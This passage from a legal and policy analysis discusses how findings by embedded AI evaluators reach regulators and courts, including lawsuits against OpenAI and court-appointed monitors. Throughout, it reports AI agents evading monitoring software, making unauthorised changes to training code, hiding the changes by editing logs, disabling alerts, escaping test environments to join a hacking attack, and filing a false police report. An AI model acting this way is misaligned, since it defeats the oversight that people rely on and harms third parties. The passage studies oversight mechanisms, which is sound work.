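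Embedded evaluators who report a developer themselves may have better protection in Europe. The AI Office has had a whistleblower channel since November 2025, and EU whistleblower law covers people who work for a company's contractors, whereas SB 53 covers only certain employees of the developer. It is unclear whether EU law would protect a METR employee working in San Francisco.

### Following one finding

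Suppose again that a developer's monitoring software missed every agent that staff launched with one internal tool, and that forty of those agents changed the next model's training code without permission. An evaluator reports this to the developer on 1 March 2028, after Illinois's audit duty has begun.

In California, the developer's lawyers would first ask whether the gap is a critical safety incident. Nobody has been harmed, and the agents did not deceive anyone, since the software wasn't monitoring them, so the lawyers would probably conclude that the company had nothing to report. The gap might appear in the next quarterly summary of risk from internal use, if the developer thought it important enough. The finding would then reach only a few officials, who can't order the company to act on it.

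If the agents had also edited their logs to hide the changes, the developer would find it much harder to argue that it need not report. It would have until 16 March to send California a short statement. The officials who received it would still have no transcripts or copy of the evaluator's findings.

In Illinois the developer would face much the same question about whether the incident qualified, and would have to report it by 4 March if it did. The finding could also reach the regulator through the auditor. If the developer had promised in its published framework to monitor all internal agents, the gap would be a material deviation and the auditor should record it in the audit report. But if the developer had promised only "appropriate monitoring", the auditor might find that it had substantially complied, and the finding would go no further.

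The findings could also arrive late. If the previous audit had ended in February, the next report might not arrive until early 2029, and the developer could then take 30 days to publish it. By then, the developer might have trained and released its next model using the altered code. The attorney general would have to decide whether to investigate based on a redacted copy, which might omit the number of agents or the name of the tool.

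The EU could investigate most fully, if the agents ran on a model available there. Unauthorised changes to training code might count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have to report within five days. Even if they did not, the code of practice requires a developer to update its report to the AI Office when it has reason to think that its case for a model's safety no longer holds. The Commission could then demand the evaluator's full findings and send experts to test the model. Confidentiality rules would probably keep the finding from the public. If the agents ran on a model that only the developer used, the Commission might never hear of them.

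An engineer told the evaluator that managers had known about the gap for three weeks, but none of these routes would reliably pass that on to regulators. An incident report covers what the model did, and an auditor checking compliance may never interview that engineer. The evaluator is the person most likely to know about the delay, but no law yet requires the evaluator to tell anyone.

### Federal inquiries and bills

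At the end of September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It is not a safety regulator, but it can compel companies and other organisations to hand over documents, so it could demand the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring system from OpenAI, or from METR and Redwood Research. It would probably be most interested in whether a developer had misled people, for example by calling its monitoring comprehensive after an evaluator had found large gaps. It isn't publicly known whether the agency has asked for any evaluator's work. The law limits what the FTC can publish from the material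 it collects, so the public might learn nothing from even a successful demand unless a lawsuit followed.

Congress has not turned the September pledges into law, and no bill introduced since then appears to deal specifically with embedded evaluators. By July, two federal legislators, one from each party, had released the "Great American AI Act" as a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. DLA Piper cites it as another proposal for independent audits.

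An older bill would give officials more direct access than any of the audit laws. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test the most advanced models. Developers would have to supply code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a model until they complied. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. The department runs the laboratories that design America's nuclear weapons, so it has more experience guarding secrets than most agencies. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

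## How findings reach courts, and monitors appointed by courts

In a lawsuit, a judge can order a developer, or anyone who has worked inside it, to hand over records that no reporting law covers. A monitor's findings may then become evidence against the developer that gave the monitor access. A judge may also appoint a monitor whom the developer would not have invited. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI faced lawsuits that raised both possibilities.

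### Getting a monitor's findings

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. California's attorney general can issue one during an investigation, before filing a lawsuit, and can ask a judge to enforce it if the response is inadequate. Once a lawsuit has begun, each side can demand relevant records from the other and subpoena outsiders, including evaluators.

A confidentiality clause doesn't allow an evaluator to ignore a subpoena. At most, it usually lets the evaluator warn the developer, which can ask the judge to block or narrow the subpoena. METR is based in California, so the state's lawyers could easily subpoena it. An evaluator based abroad would be harder to subpoena, since an American court might need a foreign court's help.

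The evaluator may have few records to hand over, though. METR and Redwood Research used OpenAI's devices for the summer pilot, so OpenAI presumably holds most of them. A company generally has to keep relevant evidence once it has good reason to expect a lawsuit. For an AI developer, that evidence should include old checkpoints and system logs as well as emails. Engineers can easily destroy it without meaning to, as OpenAI's did in May when they wiped the agents' first message board.

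A company can rarely withhold documents from a court just because they contain trade secrets, since the judge can issue a protective order. The order limits who may read sensitive documents and what they may do with them, and it often restricts the most valuable ones to outside lawyers and approved experts. Courts have already used such arrangements in copyright lawsuits against OpenAI. Experts for the authors who sued could inspect the company's training data on a secured computer with no internet connection, and a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. A court could treat the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack, or the 61-page report on OpenAI's monitoring system, in much the same way.

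Documents that the two sides exchange are usually private, but the public can normally read whatever they file with the court. A California judge may seal a filing only if some interest, such as protecting a trade secret, outweighs the public's right to see it and no narrower restriction would protect that interest. A judge would probably seal the details of an unpatched flaw but not the fact that the flaw existed. If a judge used a monitor's report to decide a case, the public would have a stronger claim to see it than it had to see the HSBC report.

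A judge may also refuse to accept an evaluator's report as proof because it is hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as evidence that what it says is true. Courts usually exclude hearsay because lawyers can't cross-examine a document. The state might therefore need one of the investigators to testify. An expert witness can rely on the report when forming an opinion, but in California the expert generally can't use it to introduce disputed facts about the case that nobody else has proved.

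During cross-examination, OpenAI's lawyers could ask the investigators of the Hugging Face attack about the mistakes their AI readers made. METR disclosed those mistakes itself, which makes its report more credible but also shows opposing lawyers what to ask about. Monitors who might have to testify should record which conclusions a person checked, and how.

A developer's own statements are much easier to use, because the hearsay rule has an exception for statements by the opposing party. If OpenAI wrote that its agents had disabled monitoring, California could use that sentence against the company without calling its author to testify. The same would probably apply to the attestations that Apollo Research can request from OpenAI, so the company's lawyers have another reason to be reluctant to sign them.

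### The risk to legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. If an AI agent broke into a server, the developer couldn't keep the break-in secret by describing it to a lawyer, but it could withhold the lawyer's memo on whether the company was liable.

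A client who voluntarily shows a privileged memo to an outsider usually loses the privilege, and others can then demand the memo. In 2004 a California appeals court held that the drug distributor McKesson had lost protection for an internal investigation by sharing the results with federal officials, even though the officials had agreed to confidentiality. A developer's lawyers could reasonably worry that showing a memo to METR would have the same effect.

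Material prepared for a lawsuit is better protected, because a company that shares it usually keeps the protection unless an opponent is likely to get it. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that Dow Chemical had not lost this protection by showing documents to its auditor, Deloitte, because Deloitte was not Dow's opponent and Dow could expect it to keep the documents confidential. An embedded evaluator isn't the developer's opponent either, but it may be free to publish its findings or obliged to report them to a regulator, so a court might doubt that the developer expected confidentiality. The terms that make an evaluator independent could therefore increase the risk of showing it legal documents.

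A developer could try to avoid the problem by having its lawyers hire the evaluator to help them give advice. The evaluator's work might then be privileged too, which would let the developer keep it secret. An evaluator hired this way would not be an independent monitor, though the arrangement is a sensible way to hire a consultant for a lawsuit.

A better approach is to keep facts and legal advice in separate documents. After an incident, engineers would write an ordinary report that evaluators could read, and lawyers would write their own memo. Since 2006, a federal law has let banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else. Legislators could extend the same protection to documents that developers show to qualified evaluators, which would remove one of the stronger reasons for withholding them.

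### How California used OpenAI's own reports

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. Bonta argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because the company knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed.

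Much of the case rests on what OpenAI has disclosed. The company told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than it had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Bonta also cites OpenAI's report in October that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). The complaint's count of the agents that joined the attack matches the count METR and Redwood Research published.

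Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. His office served a subpoena in September, and the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company has not answered the office's detailed questions. The state alleges that OpenAI sent "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that he is singling it out for a problem every major developer has found.

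OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company by saying it had commissioned and published an independent report on the attack, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The state can use the facts in such a report to show what went wrong, and OpenAI can cite the report as evidence that it responded openly.

Still, other developers may decide to look for fewer problems and write less down. Existing law gives them only limited protection. Courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a later repair to prove that a company was at fault, so OpenAI can patch a flaw without admitting fault. But courts have often allowed evidence from the investigation that found the flaw, and California courts don't recognise a general privilege for candid self-criticism.

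The evidence so far suggests that the threat of lawsuits has not kept evaluators out. Bonta said in September that his office was examining both Anthropic and OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Anthropic still gave METR employee-level access the following month. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessments on the day California sued, so it must have negotiated them while under investigation. Fear of lawsuits may have narrowed the terms, for example by encouraging OpenAI to control interviews, but there is no public evidence of this.

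That could change if a court bases a large penalty on an evaluator's findings. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If a judge counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would total only $400,000. But a judge might count misleading statements to customers instead. In a case about pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted deceptive marketing materials and imposed a penalty of about $302 million on Johnson & Johnson.

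Aviation law offers a possible compromise. People who sue for damages after an air crash can't use the conclusions of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, but they can use the facts its investigators collect. Legislators could apply a similar rule to embedded evaluators' findings in private lawsuits, while keeping the full findings available to the state. Developers would then have less reason to fear a frank report, and regulators could still act on it.

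### The pending cases

The plaintiffs in these lawsuits still have to prove their allegations. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law.

| Case | Main claims | Relief sought | Outside oversight requested | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Injunctions, penalties, and repayment of money and profits | None in published accounts | Filed on 16 November 2026 |
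| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | Deceptive practices, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, among others | Injunctions, damages and penalties | Independent safeguards and approval for new models | Motion filed on 28 September 2026 |
| Four nonprofits v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition | An injunction | None in published accounts | Filed on 12 November 2026 |
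| Brooks v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | Defective design, negligence and unfair competition | Damages and an injunction | Quarterly audits by an independent monitor | Amended complaint dated 6 November 2025 |

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI obey the law, test and develop its models safely, and pay for its violations, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. He also asked for "other equitable relief", which is broad enough to include a monitor, though he has not publicly called for one. California's unfair competition law lets a judge make whatever orders are necessary to stop an unlawful practice. The judge may also appoint a receiver, who can take control of a company's property. A monitor who only inspects and reports would be a milder remedy. OpenAI could also accept a monitor in a settlement, as it accepted commitments about its safety committee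 in the 2025 memorandum.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed against OpenAI on 1 June, was mainly about ChatGPT's effects on users and did not ask for a monitor. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, but Judge Aileen Cannon sent it back to state court. On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing any AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval (Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*).

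The motion quotes OpenAI's leaders. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that the company "should not train models" without an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. Paul Christiano, a new member of OpenAI's board, had warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models when Florida filed, so the order would mainly have affected who decided when training could resume.

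Florida's third party would be more powerful than any current embedded evaluator, because OpenAI could not develop a model without its approval. It would also have a harder job, because evaluators can look for signs of subversion but can't yet certify that a new model is safe. A cautious third party might therefore reject nearly every model, and a lenient one might approve models on weak evidence.

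It is also doubtful that an order would apply outside Florida, and OpenAI does most of its work elsewhere. The statute that Florida relies on provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state", and Tom's Hardware thinks an order would probably have no force beyond it. Courts can sometimes tell a company how to behave in other states, but a judge would need a good reason to read this statute that broadly. News reports on California's lawsuit in November did not mention a ruling on Florida's motion.

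Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI and four other AI developers. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Public Citizen and two other groups joined, lists incidents such as a false report that an AI agent submitted to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want to halt advanced AI development, according to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026).

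The groups must first show that they are entitled to sue. Under California's unfair competition law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as it did not spend them only on the lawsuit. The developers will probably dispute that the groups qualify. The complaint also relies heavily on news reports, which are enough to start a lawsuit but usually not to win one. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs will need the developers' records and may well ask for evaluators' reports.

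Among these cases, only Allan Brooks's lawsuit explicitly asks for an independent monitor. Brooks, a Canadian businessman, alleges that ChatGPT convinced him over several weeks in 2025 that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* asks the court to make OpenAI display warnings, alert emergency contacts when users express suicidal thoughts or delusions, and "submit to quarterly compliance audits by an independent monitor". The complaint does not specify the monitor's powers, pay or term.

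The request may be fairly standard. Lawyers filed Brooks's case and six others on the same day, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). They seem to have adapted the list of relief in his complaint from another client's, because it calls him "Allan Madden" by mistake. A monitor appointed under the request would mostly check how ChatGPT interacts with users. Unless the judge defined the job more broadly, the monitor would have no reason to look at the internal tests from which agents attacked Hugging Face.

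The question could come up in more cases. Reuters reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users, and that several attorneys general are investigating breaches by its models.

### The monitor at Apple

A monitor's powers depend heavily on the wording of the court order, as Apple's dispute with its monitor shows. In July 2013, after a trial, federal judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with five publishers to raise the price of e-books. She ordered Apple to change its contracts and accept a monitor for two years. In October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department.

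Apple objected almost at once. Bromwich charged $1,100 an hour plus an administrative fee, and his first bill was about $138,000 for two weeks. He wanted early interviews with senior executives and directors, although the order gave Apple 90 days to improve its antitrust policies before he evaluated them. Apple also objected when Cote proposed to let him speak to her privately, and she dropped the idea. When Apple tried to suspend the monitorship, Bromwich submitted a sworn statement, and the government used it to oppose Apple. Apple then asked Cote to remove him for bias, and she refused.

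Apple appealed. In February 2014 the federal appeals court in New York declined to suspend the monitorship, but it limited Bromwich to a narrow role that the government had accepted during oral argument. He could check whether Apple had adequate antitrust policies and had explained them to its staff, but not investigate whether employees were breaking antitrust law. He could demand only documents and interviews relevant to that check.

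In May 2015 the appeals court upheld Cote's refusal to remove Bromwich as Apple's monitor. It criticised him for submitting a statement on one side's behalf, because a monitor works for the court, but decided that neither this nor Apple's other complaints required his removal. The monitorship ended that October. The Justice Department said that Apple had never really cooperated with Bromwich but now had a meaningful compliance programme.

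Apple's resistance made the work slower and more unpleasant, but the company could not dismiss Bromwich, and Cote was certain to read his findings. However, his narrow mandate would have been a serious weakness at an AI developer. A monitor limited to OpenAI's policies could confirm that the company had a rule about watching its agents, but could not find out whether any agents had evaded the monitoring software.

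### Writing an order for an AI developer

The table shows the main terms of Apple's order and a possible version for an AI developer.

| Term | Apple's order | A possible order for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Review antitrust policies and training | Check named safety duties and test whether the safeguards work |
| Records | Relevant company documents | Transcripts, logs, code and incident files, including those for unreleased models |
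| Interviews | Any employee, who could bring a lawyer | Any employee, with no approved list and a ban on retaliation |
| Reports | To the judge, the government and Apple, about every six months | To the judge and both sides every quarter, and within days if urgent |
| Objections | In writing, within ten days | The same, with access continuing until the judge decides |
| Pay | Apple paid | The developer pays, under a budget the judge approves |
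| Term | Two years, with possible extensions | Two years, extended if the developer has not met its duties |

The mandate is the hardest part to write. A judge can punish a company for disobeying an order only if the order made clear what the company had to do. An order to develop AI safely would be too vague, because experts disagree about what safety requires. A better order would forbid OpenAI to test agents' hacking skills unless the agents are cut off from the internet, monitoring software covers all of them, and a named person reviews its alerts. A monitor could check compliance with each requirement by reading records and testing the system. The order would also need to cover unforeseen problems, for example by allowing the monitor to investigate any loss of control, even if it broke none of the listed rules.

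A broad right to read records needs limits that protect the developer. The monitor's team could leave the most sensitive files on the developer's premises, give the judge a full report under seal, and file a redacted version for the public. If the developer claimed privilege over a document, the judge or a separate lawyer could read it and decide whether the privilege applies. The judge could order that showing a document to the monitor does not waive the privilege, though other courts might not always honor that order.

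Interviews would need more protection than Apple's order provided. The right to bring a lawyer may not protect employees, because a lawyer who works for the company may report everything to managers. Employees should be able to bring their own lawyer or come alone. The order should also explicitly forbid retaliation, to fill the gaps in SB 53. A developer that fired someone for talking to the monitor could then be punished for contempt of court, which most companies would take more seriously than a contract dispute.

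The monitor should send the same report to the judge and to both sides. If one side could read the report first, the other might suspect that side of influencing the text. The developer would have ten days to object to a finding or a request for records, and the judge would settle any dispute the two sides couldn't resolve. The judge would have to hear the evidence, including the developer's answer, before imposing a penalty, because the report alone would not establish that the developer had broken the order. Bromwich's experience also suggests that the order should bar the monitor from supporting either side's motions, except to answer the judge's questions.

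Pay would probably cause another dispute. Six experts charging Bromwich's hourly rate would cost over $13 million a year if each worked 2,000 hours. OpenAI could easily afford this, but it could reasonably ask why a researcher should earn as much as a senior lawyer. The judge could set rates in advance and choose from nominees much as the Justice Department does. Few AI experts are free of ties to developers, so the judge might have to appoint a lawyer to lead the team and hire technical experts.

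A court-ordered monitor could also arrive too late. Bromwich started 18 months after the government sued Apple. At that speed, a monitor in California's case would start in May 2028, when the models that attacked Hugging Face would be long out of date. A judge could act earlier through a preliminary injunction, but would have to decide before a trial had tested the evidence, and OpenAI would almost certainly appeal. A settlement could be the fastest route, though OpenAI would have a say in the terms.
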